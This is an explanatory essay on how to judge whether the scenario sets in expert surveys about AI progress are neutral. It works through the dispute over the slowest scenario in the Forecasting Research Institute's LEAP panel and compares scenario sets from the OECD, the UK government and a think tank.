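# Neutral scenario sets in surveys of expert forecasts about AI

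## Scenario questions in AI surveys and what makes a set neutral

Researchers who survey experts about the future of artificial intelligence (AI) often describe a few possible futures and ask how likely each one is. The descriptions that respondents see together form a *scenario set*. Its *slowest scenario* has the least AI progress and its *fastest scenario* has the most. Whoever writes the set decides what counts as slow or fast, so the writer's expectations can shape the result. A set is *neutral*, or balanced, if its range, spacing, wording and labels do not favour one view of AI progress over another.

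The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has run a survey of this kind, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) describes monthly rounds of questions to 339 experts from industry, academia and policy, as well as to members of the public and a group of superforecasters, who are people with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments. LEAP's superforecasters either finished in the top 2% in a year of a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency or did very well on the public platform Good Judgment Open.

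### Why describe a future at all

AI progress has no agreed unit, which is a problem for survey questions that ask when a milestone will arrive or how high some measure will climb.

Forecast dates can differ widely even for events that sound similar. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists eight definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for AI that matches people across most kinds of work. It also cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116, 69 years later, for the full automation of labour. Part of the gap may come from what respondents think must happen in between, since building a system that can do a job in a laboratory, putting it to work in firms and visibly changing the economy are separate stages.

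LEAP also asks for dates, using a long definition of AGI. In the spring of 2026, its median expert forecast AGI by 2050, assuming that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that it exists. LEAP defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. But a footnote to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the target as beating "top human performance", which is a higher standard.

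Numerical forecasts are easier to score than scenario forecasts. In the same round, FRI asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert would need. Anyone can check the answer, but it covers only software and is little help to someone interested in household robots or laboratory research.

Even a numerical definition does not guarantee that respondents understand a question the same way. METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, ran a small pilot with FRI in which 8 experts and 10 superforecasters judged the chance of a threefold acceleration in "effective compute", a term that combines growth in computing power with improvements in method. The question defined the threshold as the same relative growth within two years that the field saw from 2018 to 2024. Based on the participants'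 written explanations, METR still suspected that some of them had understood the concepts differently. The experts generally thought such an acceleration would imply AGI, while the superforecasters were split.

A scenario can describe AI progress without a single unit of measurement by covering many abilities at once. LEAP's three scenarios cover research, problem-solving, creative work, independent action and robotics. Each respondent must then decide privately how much weight to give each ability. FRI acknowledges in the question that people may expect slow progress in some abilities and fast progress in others, and asks them to choose the scenario that fits best overall. Two experts could therefore agree about every ability in 2030 and still choose different scenarios, because one gives more weight to robotics and the other to software.

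### Scenarios as answer options and as conditions

Surveys can use scenarios as answer options. For the end of 2030, the average expert on LEAP's panel gave 28% to the slow scenario and 23% to the rapid one.

A scenario can also serve as a condition that respondents suppose to be true before they answer a different question. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists to suppose that the rapid scenario had come about and to forecast US economic growth in that world. The economists forecast 3.5% a year. The purpose was to separate disagreement about what AI will be able to do from disagreement about what capable AI would do to the economy. FRI has used the same method to study dangers from AI in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

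Bias in a scenario set distorts survey results more directly when the scenarios are answer options. The percentages must add up to 100, so rewriting one description changes the share left for the others. Respondents who expect a future missing from the set can't report it unless the survey has a *residual option*, such as "less progress than any of these". Readers also tend to remember a scenario's label and percentage but forget its page-long description.

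A scenario can be extreme without distorting the answers, because respondents don't have to believe it to reason from it. A set becomes less neutral when it omits a possible outcome or when its descriptions already contain the answer. If no scenario describes a stall, the survey can't show what economists expect in one. A scenario which says that firms have replaced their clerks already contains part of the answer to a question about employment. Karger and colleagues guarded against the second problem by telling respondents that the scenarios described what AI could do, and that regulation, social norms or the difficulty of integrating it might delay its use.

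Readers can also mistake a conditional forecast for a causal claim. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, gives the example of asking how a Democratic election victory would affect the chances of a stock market crash. "Affect" implies causation, but a conditional forecast covers only how likely a crash is in worlds where the Democrats win. Similarly, worlds with rapid AI progress may also have plentiful capital and no major war, and some of the 3.5% could be due to those conditions.

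The two uses meet when an analyst combines them. If *p* is the probability of each scenario and *g* the growth expected in it, overall expected growth is

*p*₁*g*₁ + *p*₂*g*₂ + *p*₃*g*₃,

provided that the scenarios do not overlap and leave nothing out. With invented figures of 40% for slow progress (growth of 2%), 40% for moderate (2.5%) and 20% for rapid (3.5%), the total is 2.5%. Now suppose that a quarter of the "rapid" probability really stood for a far more extreme future with growth of 20%, which the respondent filed under "rapid" for want of anywhere better. Her true expectation is about 3.3%. Every answer she gave was honest, and the combined figure is still wrong because the set stopped too early.

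### Four requirements

Neutrality is easier to judge in parts than as a whole, since a set can be fair in one respect and lopsided in another.

*Coverage* is how fully a set of scenarios spans the range of outcomes that informed people think possible. That range can be very wide. Among the economists Karger and colleagues review, Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add around 0.07 percentage points to annual productivity growth, while Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu give roughly even odds to "explosive growth" by 2100 if AI can broadly replace human labour.

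*Spacing* is the distance between neighbouring scenarios. It should be similar across the set unless the writer has a reason to vary it.

*Even-handed wording and labels* means that no description makes its scenario sound like the sensible choice or the silly one. Words such as "normal", "baseline" and "hype" clearly do. "Slow" does so less obviously, because readers have to decide what speed to compare it with.

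A *stated starting point* describes for respondents what AI can do today, using the same standard of cost and reliability as the scenarios. LEAP gives a historical baseline for most of its numerical questions, such as an estimate that driverless cars made 0.27% of US ride-hailing trips in late 2024, but it gives none for its scenario question. Baselines can also cause problems. For the share of US work hours in which people use generative AI, FRI showed respondents a figure of 2% from an early version of a study whose later version implied about 4%.

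A scenario set can meet some of the requirements and fail others, as an invented survey shows. Suppose that the survey measures progress by the longest task AI can finish unaided, that the figure today is 4 hours, and that informed people think it could be anywhere from 4 to 1,600 hours (forty working weeks) in 2030.

| Set | Slowest | Middle | Fastest | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
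| A | 40 hours | 160 hours | 640 hours | Spacing (each step is fourfold) | Coverage (nothing near today's level or near 1,600 hours) |
| B | 4 hours | 8 hours | 1,600 hours | Coverage | Spacing (a twofold step, then a 200-fold one) |
| C | 4 hours, "stagnation" | 80 hours, "normal progress" | 1,600 hours, "the hype comes true" | Coverage and spacing (each step is twentyfold) | Labels |
| D | 4 hours | 80 hours | 1,600 hours | Coverage, spacing and labels | Starting point (respondents never see today's figure) |

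In set A, a respondent who expects 10 hours has to choose a scenario with four times as much. In set B, if people choose the scenario closest in proportion, someone who expects 110 hours will choose 8 hours and someone who expects 120 will choose 1,600, although their forecasts are almost the same. Respondents will read the slowest scenario in set D differently depending on what they think AI can do today, even though the set itself appears faultless. Someone who believes that AI can manage only half an hour today will read that scenario as an eightfold advance, while a better-informed respondent will read it as a standstill.

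Spacing also depends on the choice of scale, and the table uses one without justification. The midpoint between 4 and 1,600 hours is 80 hours on a logarithmic scale and 802 hours on a linear one. A logarithmic scale comes naturally to people who think progress compounds, which is one of the views in dispute.

### Neutral relative to whom?

A set can meet all four requirements and still strike some readers as slanted, because people measure balance from different places.

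Some people judge a set's neutrality against AI's current abilities. On this view, a balanced set has a scenario at or near the present level, and the others move away from it in equal steps. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), a forum post, takes roughly this view and calls LEAP's slowest scenario "extremely aggressive". Anyone can check a set against this standard without polling experts. But the standard treats no change as the neutral starting point, and in a field that has been moving quickly, an abrupt halt is as strong a prediction as a sudden leap.

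Others measure balance by expert opinion and want each scenario, or at least the two ends, to attract a similar share of belief. LEAP's two ends are fairly close, at 28% and 23%. But the writer has to know how opinion is distributed before running the survey meant to measure it, and has to decide whose opinion counts. In LEAP, the median forecast for when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public, so no single set of dates would divide all three groups evenly.

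The remaining standard is the full range of what is physically or economically possible, whether or not anybody on the panel expects it. Epoch AI's *AI 2030* argues that exponential growth in computing power and investment will probably continue to 2030, which makes it hard to dismiss a very fast scenario by claiming that the inputs will run out. At the other extreme, Sarma and colleagues list a technical plateau, a shortage of computing power, tighter credit, a public backlash and regulation as things that could halt progress, but they don't develop that scenario and instead assume that the present course continues. Using possibility as the standard helps keep both extremes in the set, but it doesn't account for likelihood, so a set that follows it strictly may consist mostly of futures that hardly anyone expects.

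These standards can conflict. In the invented example, suppose that a third of expert belief lies below 100 hours, a third between 100 and 400, and a third above 400. If distances are measured as ratios, scenarios of 50, 200 and 800 hours would split opinion evenly. But the slowest is more than twelve times what AI can do today, so a critic who measures from the present will call the whole set aggressive. A set of 4, 80 and 1,600 hours avoids this objection by starting at today's level, but hardly anyone on this panel will choose its slowest scenario. Suppose also that calculations based on chips, power and money give a ceiling of 160,000 hours. The midpoint between the present and that ceiling, again measured by ratio, is 800 hours, which was the fastest scenario in the set that split opinion evenly. No set can meet all three standards here, so the writer should state which one the set follows.

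A scenario set that divides experts evenly matches the panel's opinions, but the panel as a whole may be wrong, so an even split doesn't prove that the set is fair. For example, when LEAP's spring 2026 round opened on 20 April, the longest software task that AI could complete with 80% success took a human expert 1.5 hours, and the median expert forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, three days before the round closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new model. A scenario set centred on the median forecast would have divided the experts evenly, but its middle scenario for December would have been close to what AI could already do in May.

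## The LEAP panel's three scenarios and the dispute over the slowest one

FRI asked the LEAP panel its scenario question in the survey's first round, in the summer of 2025. Days after FRI published the answers that November, a critic argued that even the slowest scenario assumed a great deal of progress, and one of the survey's authors defended the scenario. Much of the argument was about the exact wording of the question and the scenarios.

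### What FRI asked

Murphy and colleagues print the full question, which asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would say, at the end of 2030, that slow, moderate or rapid progress best matched the general level of AI progress. FRI plans to put that choice to the panel in December 2030, or to another panel with a similar mix (40% computer scientists, 35% policy specialists, 15% people from industry and 10% economists). Respondents were therefore predicting how a panel would vote, although FRI first reported their answers as probabilities.

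The question was about what AI would be able to do, whether or not anyone used it. A system that could replace a call centre would count even if the law forbade companies to install it. A system's computing could cost no more than what a suitable professional would have earned in 2025 for spending the same time on the task, and the system typically had to be at least as reliable as people who did the task professionally that year.

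These conditions don't fit every part of the scenarios. The cost limit covers only computing, so a household robot could meet it no matter how expensive its body is. The robots in the slow scenario need occasional human help, which a strict reader could take as failing the reliability condition. Respondents had to decide whether the general condition or the particular description took priority.

FRI also told respondents that "reasonable people may disagree" with its idea of slow, moderate and rapid progress, but respondents who rejected these labels still had to use them.

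### The scenarios side by side

Each description runs to several paragraphs and covers a dozen or so abilities. These are the main ones.

| Domain | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Literature reviews as good as a capable PhD student's; nearly all breakthroughs still come from human-run labs | Autonomous labs with human assistants make quick but incremental advances, for example in solar cells | Autonomous researchers do years of work in days, weeks or months and create new cancer cures |
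| Software | About half of the freelance jobs that take an experienced person 8 hours | Almost all freelance jobs of up to 5 days | No human freelancer does better than AI |
| Writing | Respectable short stories; novels need heavy rewriting | Novels that a mainstream publisher could release after normal editing | Novels of Pulitzer or Booker Prize quality |
| Music | A 3-minute song as good as a major-label release | A 5-minute song as good as the best major-label releases | An album as good as the Grammy Album of the Year |
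| Household robots | Make coffee and handle the dishwasher in some modern homes, slowly and with occasional help | Do the same in any US home, as fast and reliably as most people | Do the dishes in any home in the world, faster than most people, and fix the plumbing |
| Driving | Better than in 2025, but no car can drive everywhere a person can | Cars can drive anywhere a human driver can | Cars are 99.9% safer than human drivers and can leave the road |

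The distance between neighbouring scenarios varies from row to row. In software, assuming an eight-hour working day, the move from slow to moderate makes the jobs five times longer and raises the share that AI can handle from half to nearly all. The move from moderate to rapid can't be measured in job length, because FRI switched from measuring jobs to comparing AI with people. In driving, "99.9% safer" would mean one accident for every thousand that human drivers have, which is far more demanding than being able to drive anywhere.

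The slow scenario also mixes achievements with limits. Its parts on driving and scientific breakthroughs mostly describe what AI still can't do, so a complete halt in AI progress in 2025 would match them quite well. Its parts on household robots and freelance software describe what AI has learned to do, so a halt would match them only if AI could already do that work in 2025, and people disagreed about whether it could.

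### How the panel answered

On average, the experts gave the slow scenario 28% and the rapid one 23%, which leaves about 49% for the moderate scenario. FRI had introduced the moderate scenario as a "middle-of-the-road future", which may have made it sound like the safe choice.

Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 14% on average, and members of the public gave it 26%. The groups' forecasts differed mainly in this figure. The public's answer was unusual, since on most LEAP questions the public expected less progress than the experts did. The middle half of experts gave the rapid scenario between 10% and 30%, and about one in ten gave it 50% or more. One expert called it "unhinged", while another wrote that it essentially described AGI, which they thought was as likely as not by 2030.

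In the sample explanations that Murphy and colleagues published for the slow scenario, experts hardly mentioned its contents. One argued that big systems take longer than four or five years to change. Another saw nothing in the two and a half years since ChatGPT's release to justify expecting rapid progress in the next five, and a third thought that AI hype had peaked. All gave reasons to doubt fast change, but none discussed whether AI would be able to load a dishwasher or complete half of a freelancer's day-long jobs. They may have chosen the scenario as much because it was labeled "slow" as because of its description.

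FRI summarised the slow scenario in two ways. In the executive summary, it reported a 28% chance that progress would "plateau at close-to-current levels", with few improvements in ability. In the main text, it gave the same 28% as the chance of a future in which AI is widely useful but does not transform society. These could be very different futures, because AI could improve a great deal after 2025 and still not transform society.

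### Bouchard's objection

The dispute began when an FRI employee quoted the survey's result for the rapid scenario to Yarrow Bouchard, who thought AGI by 2030 extremely unlikely, and told her that she should raise her estimate because of it. She looked up the question and published her criticism as *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*.

Bouchard mainly objected that respondents had no way to say that AI would stagnate. The slowest scenario was, in her words, "either nearly AGI or AGI outright". She cited the work that AI would largely automate in it, including that of research assistants, software engineers, customer service staff, musicians and travel agents. She also noted that AI in this scenario "rarely" finds new solutions to difficult problems, which could mean that it sometimes does. She would have preferred a slowest scenario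 in which AI more or less stands still until 2031, or improves only modestly.

Calling the slow scenario AGI was an exaggeration, because the AI it describes falls well short of the definition of AGI that LEAP used in 2026. That AI fails at half of day-long software jobs and can't write a publishable novel without heavy human rewriting, and people still make nearly all scientific breakthroughs. But Bouchard's objection holds even without the comparison to AGI, as long as the slowest scenario is far enough beyond the AI of 2025 that informed people could think AI might not reach it.

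In December Bouchard added some evidence of such a gap. Users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, expected robots that could do various household chores to arrive in mid-2032, about a year and a half after the date in LEAP's slow scenario, even though she considered these users optimistic about AI. If that was their median forecast, they gave such robots less than an even chance of arriving by the end of 2030, so the slowest scenario was hardly a minimum, at least for robots.

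The comparison is valid only if both questions describe the same kind of robot, and Bouchard acknowledged that this depended on interpretation. LEAP's robots can be slow, can ask for help and need to work in only some modern homes, so they might arrive well before a more capable machine. Robots are also only one part of the scenario, so the evidence supports her on that part without showing that the whole scenario was unachievable.

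### The defence of the question

Connacher Murphy, the LEAP report's first author, began his reply in the comments by noting that forum posts by FRI staff were not official positions. Benjamin Tereick also defended the survey. He disclosed that he had recommended a major grant to FRI that year and had discussed LEAP with its staff several times.

Both relied on the words "best matching". If AI progress fell short of the slow scenario, that scenario would still be the closest of the three, so a respondent who expected stagnation could assign it to "slow". This is correct, so the question did not strictly exclude anyone. Bouchard answered that this missed her point, because she was worried about anchoring, the tendency of people's answers to drift towards whatever a question puts in front of them. Someone who reads that "slow" means robots in kitchens may come to think a standstill is less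 likely. Respondents can count their belief in stagnation towards "slow" under the "best matching" rule, but reading the question may still change how strong that belief is.

The rule also makes the 28% hard to interpret, because the figure combines respondents who expect no further progress with others who expect AI to advance exactly as far as the slow scenario describes. FRI summarized the whole figure as the chance of a plateau, though only the first group expects one.

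Murphy wrote that FRI had not designed the question to capture "extreme possibilities". Bouchard asked whether "extreme" included anything much slower than the slow scenario. She worried that, if it did, FRI was building its own forecasts into the survey. Murphy replied that "extreme" referred only to futures above or below this question's scale and implied nothing about how likely they were.

That answers the charge that the authors had dismissed stagnation as improbable. But it doesn't explain why they ended the scale where they did, since this definition makes any future they left out extreme. The executive summary suggests a more innocent explanation than a hidden forecast. If the authors believed the slow scenario was close to what AI could already do in 2025, they would have thought the set included something like stagnation, and would have based its lower end on their judgement of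 present AI rather than on a forecast.

Murphy also argued, on practical grounds, that describing every possible future would require many scenarios, and that long surveys make people answer carelessly. This is a good reason to offer few scenarios, but it doesn't help decide which ones. Bouchard was willing to keep three and make the slowest one slower. An extra option for progress slower than all three would have added one line to a question whose slow scenario alone runs to more than 300 words.

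### What could AI do in 2025?

Readers disagreed about the slow scenario largely because they disagreed about how capable AI already was. Tereick thought that most of the abilities in it were "pretty close to what we already have in 2025". He took the scenario to mean that AI could do some of the tasks in a job without replacing the worker. Murphy reported that some people believed AI had already achieved the slow scenario. One panellist wrote that the moderate scenario sounded achievable "even today" if firms properly integrated the latest systems, but was less sure about the robots.

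Toby Crisford, another commenter under Bouchard's post, found it hard to believe that anyone could think AI had already reached the slow scenario. He said AI would have to do anything a competent human assistant could do in an hour, and asked whether that included puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. He read some parts more strictly than FRI had written them. The scenario limits the assistant's work to well-defined tasks, and where Crisford wrote of hit songs, it requires a song as good as a major-label release.

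People with very different expectations can therefore give the same answer about the slow scenario, as they could with the invented set that left out today's figure. A panellist who thinks that by 2025 AI had reached the level the scenario describes, and gives it 40%, is predicting that progress might stop. Another who thinks AI is far below that level can also give it 40%, but is predicting years of steady improvement.

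Crisford proposed separating the two issues. The slow scenario would be "No significant improvement in AI capabilities from 2025", perhaps with much wider use, and a separate question would cover what AI can do now. People who disagree about today's AI can still agree on what it would mean for AI to stop improving, so they could all use this scenario the same way. The separate question would also let analysts check whether those who expect rapid progress simply have a higher opinion of existing systems.

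His version would let the set cover slower progress, but it would leave a gap if the other scenarios stay as they are. A respondent who expects what FRI called slow progress would have to choose between no significant improvement and the moderate scenario. To fill the gap, FRI would have to keep the old slow scenario as a fourth option or rewrite the moderate one.

Murphy replied that FRI had developed and tested versions of the question with a section on AI's current abilities, but that the extra length could make answers less accurate. Murphy agreed that people's views of current AI would affect their forecasts, but argued that other LEAP questions depended less on those views.

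### What a low share for "slow" can show

Tereick's most interesting argument used the survey answers. He reasoned that if the panel had found the slow scenario very demanding, most respondents would have expected AI to fall short of it, and under the "best matching" rule they would have assigned their percentages to "slow". The average expert gave it only 28%. The scenario therefore can't have seemed wildly wrong as a minimum to most respondents, unless the wording affected them extremely strongly.

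Bouchard objected that any result could be used as evidence against bias. She imagined a survey in which the slow scenario received 95%, moderate 4% and rapid 1%. A defender could then say that the wording had obviously not influenced respondents. She argued that if a low figure and a high one both count as evidence against bias, neither should. She compared Tereick's reasoning to judging a drug from a trial without a control group.

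Tereick's evidence concerns where the panel's stated expectations lie in relation to the scenarios. A 95% share for "slow" would have supported Bouchard's complaint that the set started too high, because almost the whole panel would have placed its expectations near or below the bottom. The actual share was 28%, which counts against that complaint. Bouchard's objection, however, concerns how far the scenarios had already shaped those expectations, which can't be determined from any answers to a single version of the question.

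Two invented panels show the difference. Suppose that their members hold the following beliefs before they see LEAP's question.

| Future at the end of 2030 | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| Little or no change since 2025 | 8% | 40% |
| Close to the slow scenario | 20% | 15% |
| Close to the moderate scenario | 49% | 32% |
| Close to the rapid scenario | 23% | 13% |

Panel A's members keep their beliefs when they read the scenarios. They count "little or no change" as slow and answer 28%, 49% and 23%, which are LEAP's actual results. Panel B's members would answer 55%, 32% and 13% if the wording had no effect. But they take the scenarios as a sign that well-informed researchers don't expect stagnation, so they move 27 percentage points from "slow" to the faster scenarios and give the same answers as panel A. Tereick would be right about panel A and Bouchard about panel B, but nobody could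 use the published figures to tell which panel had answered.

Panel B would have to move about half of its belief in slow progress, and Tereick thought such a large effect implausible. Bouchard pointed to earlier surveys in which a change of wording had moved answers enormously. Murphy accepted that framing matters but thought one of Bouchard's examples, on the risk of human extinction, had more to do with the difficulty of measuring very small probabilities.

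Even for panel A, 28% is only an upper limit on the belief that AI will fall short of the slow scenario. It is higher than the 23% for the rapid scenario, which FRI described in several paragraphs. How much the omission of stagnation affected the result depends on how much of the 28% stood for it. If most of it did, the set left out a future that the panel took at least as seriously as some of those it included.

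Tereick also suggested checking the scenario answers against the rest of the survey. Other LEAP questions allowed very low answers, so if the scenario wording had a strong effect, it should either appear in those answers too or make the scenario answers inconsistent with them. Bouchard had looked briefly at the other questions and found them hard to compare one to one.

LEAP also asked about FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which AI scored 19% at the time. Anyone who expected AI to stall could have answered 19% for 2030 without reading the scenarios. But about three-quarters of the experts Murphy and colleagues surveyed predicted 60% or more. This supports Tereick better than the scenario result does, because it shows that few of the experts expected AI's mathematical ability to stop improving. It doesn't show what they expected of household robots, and in their written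 explanations the panelists cited robotics more consistently than anything else as a limit on AI.

Murphy preferred a question on how AI's effect on society by 2040 would compare with that of past technologies, from a leading brand of windscreen wipers to the rise of humans. Experts gave a 16% probability to an effect no greater than the video recorder's. The scale reaches low enough, but it measures AI's effect rather than its ability. Some panellists thought AI had already matched credit cards and social media, the examples one level above the video recorder. Someone who expected AI to stop improving in 2025 could therefore choose that level, and their answer would not show that they expected stagnation.

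### Does the fastest scenario go far enough?

Forecasts by the leaders of AI companies can be used to test the rapid scenario, the fastest in the set. Murphy and colleagues quote several of these leaders and conclude that their panel expects much slower progress. Part of their evidence is the panel's 23% for the rapid scenario, which they describe as matching "some of these claims".

The rapid scenario comes closest to the forecast of Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. In August 2025 he expected AI with all of humanity's cognitive abilities in perhaps five to ten years, possibly nearer five. The scenario covers what he described even if it arrives on the earliest of those dates.

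Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expected AI that was better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. That is roughly the level of the rapid scenario, but at least three years earlier. If he were right and progress continued, AI at the end of 2030 would be well beyond any scenario in LEAP's set. Sam Altman of OpenAI predicted AGI before Donald Trump's second term ends in January 2029, which would also leave nearly two years for further progress by the end of 2030.

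LEAP's rapid scenario would be a huge change from 2025, but Elon Musk's forecast goes much further. He was almost certain that AI would exceed the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI agents run a film studio as well as a highly competent chief executive would, but people still set the high-level vision.

However, the rapid scenario requires more progress in robotics than some of these forecasts do. Hassabis was speaking of cognitive abilities, and Anthropic's forecast that AI would equal Nobel Prize winners by 2027 concerned intellectual ones. Neither requires a robot that can repair a sink in an unfamiliar home. One panellist expected rapid progress in most domains but only moderate progress in robotics. Someone with that view could agree with the company leaders about AI's intelligence and still give considerable weight to the moderate scenario.

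The set therefore leaves out outcomes at both extremes, but this doesn't make it balanced. Omitting superhuman intelligence doesn't help someone who wanted to predict stagnation. Without a common unit for the two omissions, it is also impossible to say which is larger.

Problems with the fastest scenario weakened the conclusion FRI drew from it less. Futures beyond the rapid scenario count as rapid, so the 23% already includes respondents who agree with Musk. Leaving aside people who hesitated because of the robots, belief in the company leaders' forecasts should be lower than 23%, which strengthens the claim that the panel was sceptical of them. FRI acknowledged that it could not compare these forecasts directly with LEAP's questions. News coverage could easily omit that caveat, and Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* presented rapid progress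 as the tech leaders' own timeline.

### What FRI conceded

Murphy conceded that FRI should have included the words "best matching" when reporting the results, and promised to add them to the paper. FRI also rewrote the figures as predicted shares of the panel's vote after criticism, which the forum user titotal later set out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*.

In the comments under Bouchard's post, Murphy agreed that the framing could have affected the answers and said that FRI was building tests of such effects into LEAP. Murphy added that some people at FRI found the scenario questions much less convincing than the rest of the survey. The employee whose argument with Bouchard had started the dispute largely withdrew the claim that the result should change Bouchard's mind. The employee, who had also been one of the forecasters, admitted having misunderstood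 what the percentages meant.

Murphy largely defended the choices behind the question and did not concede that the slow scenario was too fast. Tereick, who did not work for FRI, however, accepted that the question could have been better phrased and might have included an option for progress "falling behind all of the three scenarios".

In the spring of 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's panel a different question, about when a "rapid AI progress" scenario would arrive. This design doesn't require anyone to define the slowest future, because a respondent who expects little progress can give a very late date. But the answers still depend on how the survey describes rapid progress, and they give little information about what a sceptic expects in the meantime.

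## Where authors' own expectations enter as a scenario set is written

Any decision an author makes in writing a scenario set can unintentionally bias it. A *fast-progress author*, who expects AI to improve enormously by the end date, and a *slow-progress author*, who expects little improvement, will leave out different futures, because each will omit those they consider too unlikely to be worth a respondent's time.

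Governments and research institutes have written their own scenario sets, mainly to help officials plan, and made several of these decisions differently from FRI.

### What AI can do today

The author can leave today's AI out of the question to keep it short, as FRI did, or include either a general description of today's AI or a measurement of it. A measurement gives all respondents the same starting point, as long as they accept it.

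An author's own view can easily influence the choice of measurement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading systems in 2025 could complete software tasks that take a person 2.5 hours with a 50% success rate, but only 20- to 30-minute tasks with an 80% success rate. An author who expects fast progress will be drawn to the 2.5-hour figure, which makes a future of four-hour tasks look almost like a standstill. An author who expects slow progress will prefer the half-hour figure, which makes the same future look like an eightfold advance to any reader who misses the change in success rate. The first author will also tend to mention that these systems reached gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad questions, and the second that they had trouble counting the objects in a picture.

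Even a careful starting point goes out of date quickly. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) wrote the scenario set in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* for the OECD, using evidence up to October 2025. For their slowest scenario, they took the length of software task that AI could complete with a 50% success rate and doubled it to allow for a little more progress, which gave 4 hours for 2030. METR's estimate for February 2026, the month they published, was 12 hours, as cited in the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026).

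By this measure, AI had already advanced three times further than the slowest scenario described for 2030. The measure covers only software tasks, and AI may still be close to the scenario in other abilities. But an author who wants to describe a standstill should either date the starting point or define it as whatever AI can do when the respondent answers.

### The end date

LEAP, the OECD and the UK government chose 2030 for their scenarios. Researchers can soon check forecasts for a near date, and estimates of chip and electricity supply extend to about 2030. A later date gives slower fields such as robotics time to change. The author can also drop the date and ask when a scenario will arrive, as FRI did in 2026.

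The same description can be a cautious forecast for one December and a bold one for the December before, because AI capabilities can change a lot in a year. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles roughly every seven months, which means it grows by a factor of 2^(12/7), or about 3.3, in a year. Someone who assumes a doubling every four months would expect it to grow eightfold.

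An author who expects fast progress tends to choose an early date for the scenarios, because they expect the important changes to have happened by then. This makes some respondents look more sceptical than they are. A few of the experts Hobbs and colleagues consulted expected fairly slow progress to 2030 but thought AI would reach the level of the fastest scenario in later decades. Asked only about 2030, they would give the same answers as people who think AI will never reach that level. An author who expects slow progress might choose a date so close that little could change by then, and then treat a high share for the slowest scenario as doubt about AI in general.

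Scenarios that describe AI at a single date also leave out how it got there. AI could reach the same level by improving rapidly until 2027 and then stopping, or by improving steadily for five years. The Government Office for Science partly deals with this by giving each of its scenarios a short outlook to 2040.

### The slowest future

A set can begin with a decline, a standstill or continued but slower progress. A decline is possible if, for example, high costs or new laws take systems off the market. A standstill is easy to understand and gives sceptics an option that matches their view. Slower progress makes better use of a limited number of options if nearly everyone expects at least some improvement.

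Hobbs and colleagues begin with a standstill. Bengio and colleagues reprint their four classes of scenario in a shorter form.

| OECD class | AI in 2030 | Robots in 2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Does tasks that take people hours, but makes errors and needs detailed instructions and review | Simple tasks in heavily controlled settings | Airliner speed, which levelled off around 1960 |
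| Progress slows | Useful assistant for clearly defined tasks that take people hours or days | Limited tasks in controlled settings such as factories | Antibiotic discovery, which slowed after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Expert collaborator that can do many month-long professional tasks on a computer | Some tasks outside controlled settings | Moore's law, the doubling of chips' computing power about every two years |
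| Progress accelerates | Matches or surpasses people at cognitive work and can revise its own strategy | Complex tasks in many industries, but usually worse than people | DNA sequencing, which improved ever faster from 2000 to 2020 |

In the OECD set, "progress stalls" describes roughly the AI of 2025. Hobbs and colleagues rate nine abilities on a scale where 5 is human level, and all nine ratings stay about the same in this scenario. LEAP's slowest scenario has robots working in some homes, whereas robots in the OECD set mostly stay in controlled settings even when progress slows rather than stalls. In robotics, LEAP's slowest scenario is closer to "progress continues". In software, its eight-hour jobs are twice as long as the tasks in "progress stalls", although the two sets use different kinds of task.

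Someone who expects no improvement can find that future described in the OECD's set and doesn't need LEAP's "best matching" rule.

Hobbs and colleagues included a standstill even though they argue that some new algorithms will probably appear and that more computing power should bring at least small gains. The experts they consulted mostly expected AI at the level of "slows" or "continues", so the set has one class below those expectations and one above. The authors kept every future that the evidence couldn't rule out, which is a good way to keep their own forecasts from shaping the set.

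The Government Office for Science made the opposite choice. It scores AI's capability from 1 to 5, and even a score of 1 means systems "substantially more capable than those available today". In *Slow Burn*, its scenario with the least disruption, progress slows only after 2028, and by 2030 AI writes nearly all code. The office lists continued improvement in AI among its key findings, so readers can at least see the expectation behind its choice.

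*The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, begins with a scenario called *Plateau*. In this scenario, models keep improving into 2026 before a shortage of good training data and money holds them back.

| Set | Number of scenarios | Slowest scenario, compared with AI when the authors wrote it | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP | 3 | Disputed, since some readers thought AI had already reached it | Asking a panel for forecasts |
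| Hobbs and colleagues | 4 | About the same | Planning, without probabilities |
| Government Office for Science | 5, at three levels of progress | Substantially more capable | Testing policies, without probabilities |
| CFG | 5, with two endings each | Somewhat more capable, then a plateau | Testing policies |

Leaving out a standstill makes a scenario set less useful, even if the set is meant only for planning. A government department can use *Slow Burn* to test its plans against weak economic gains from AI, but none of the five scenarios lets it test them against AI that stops improving.

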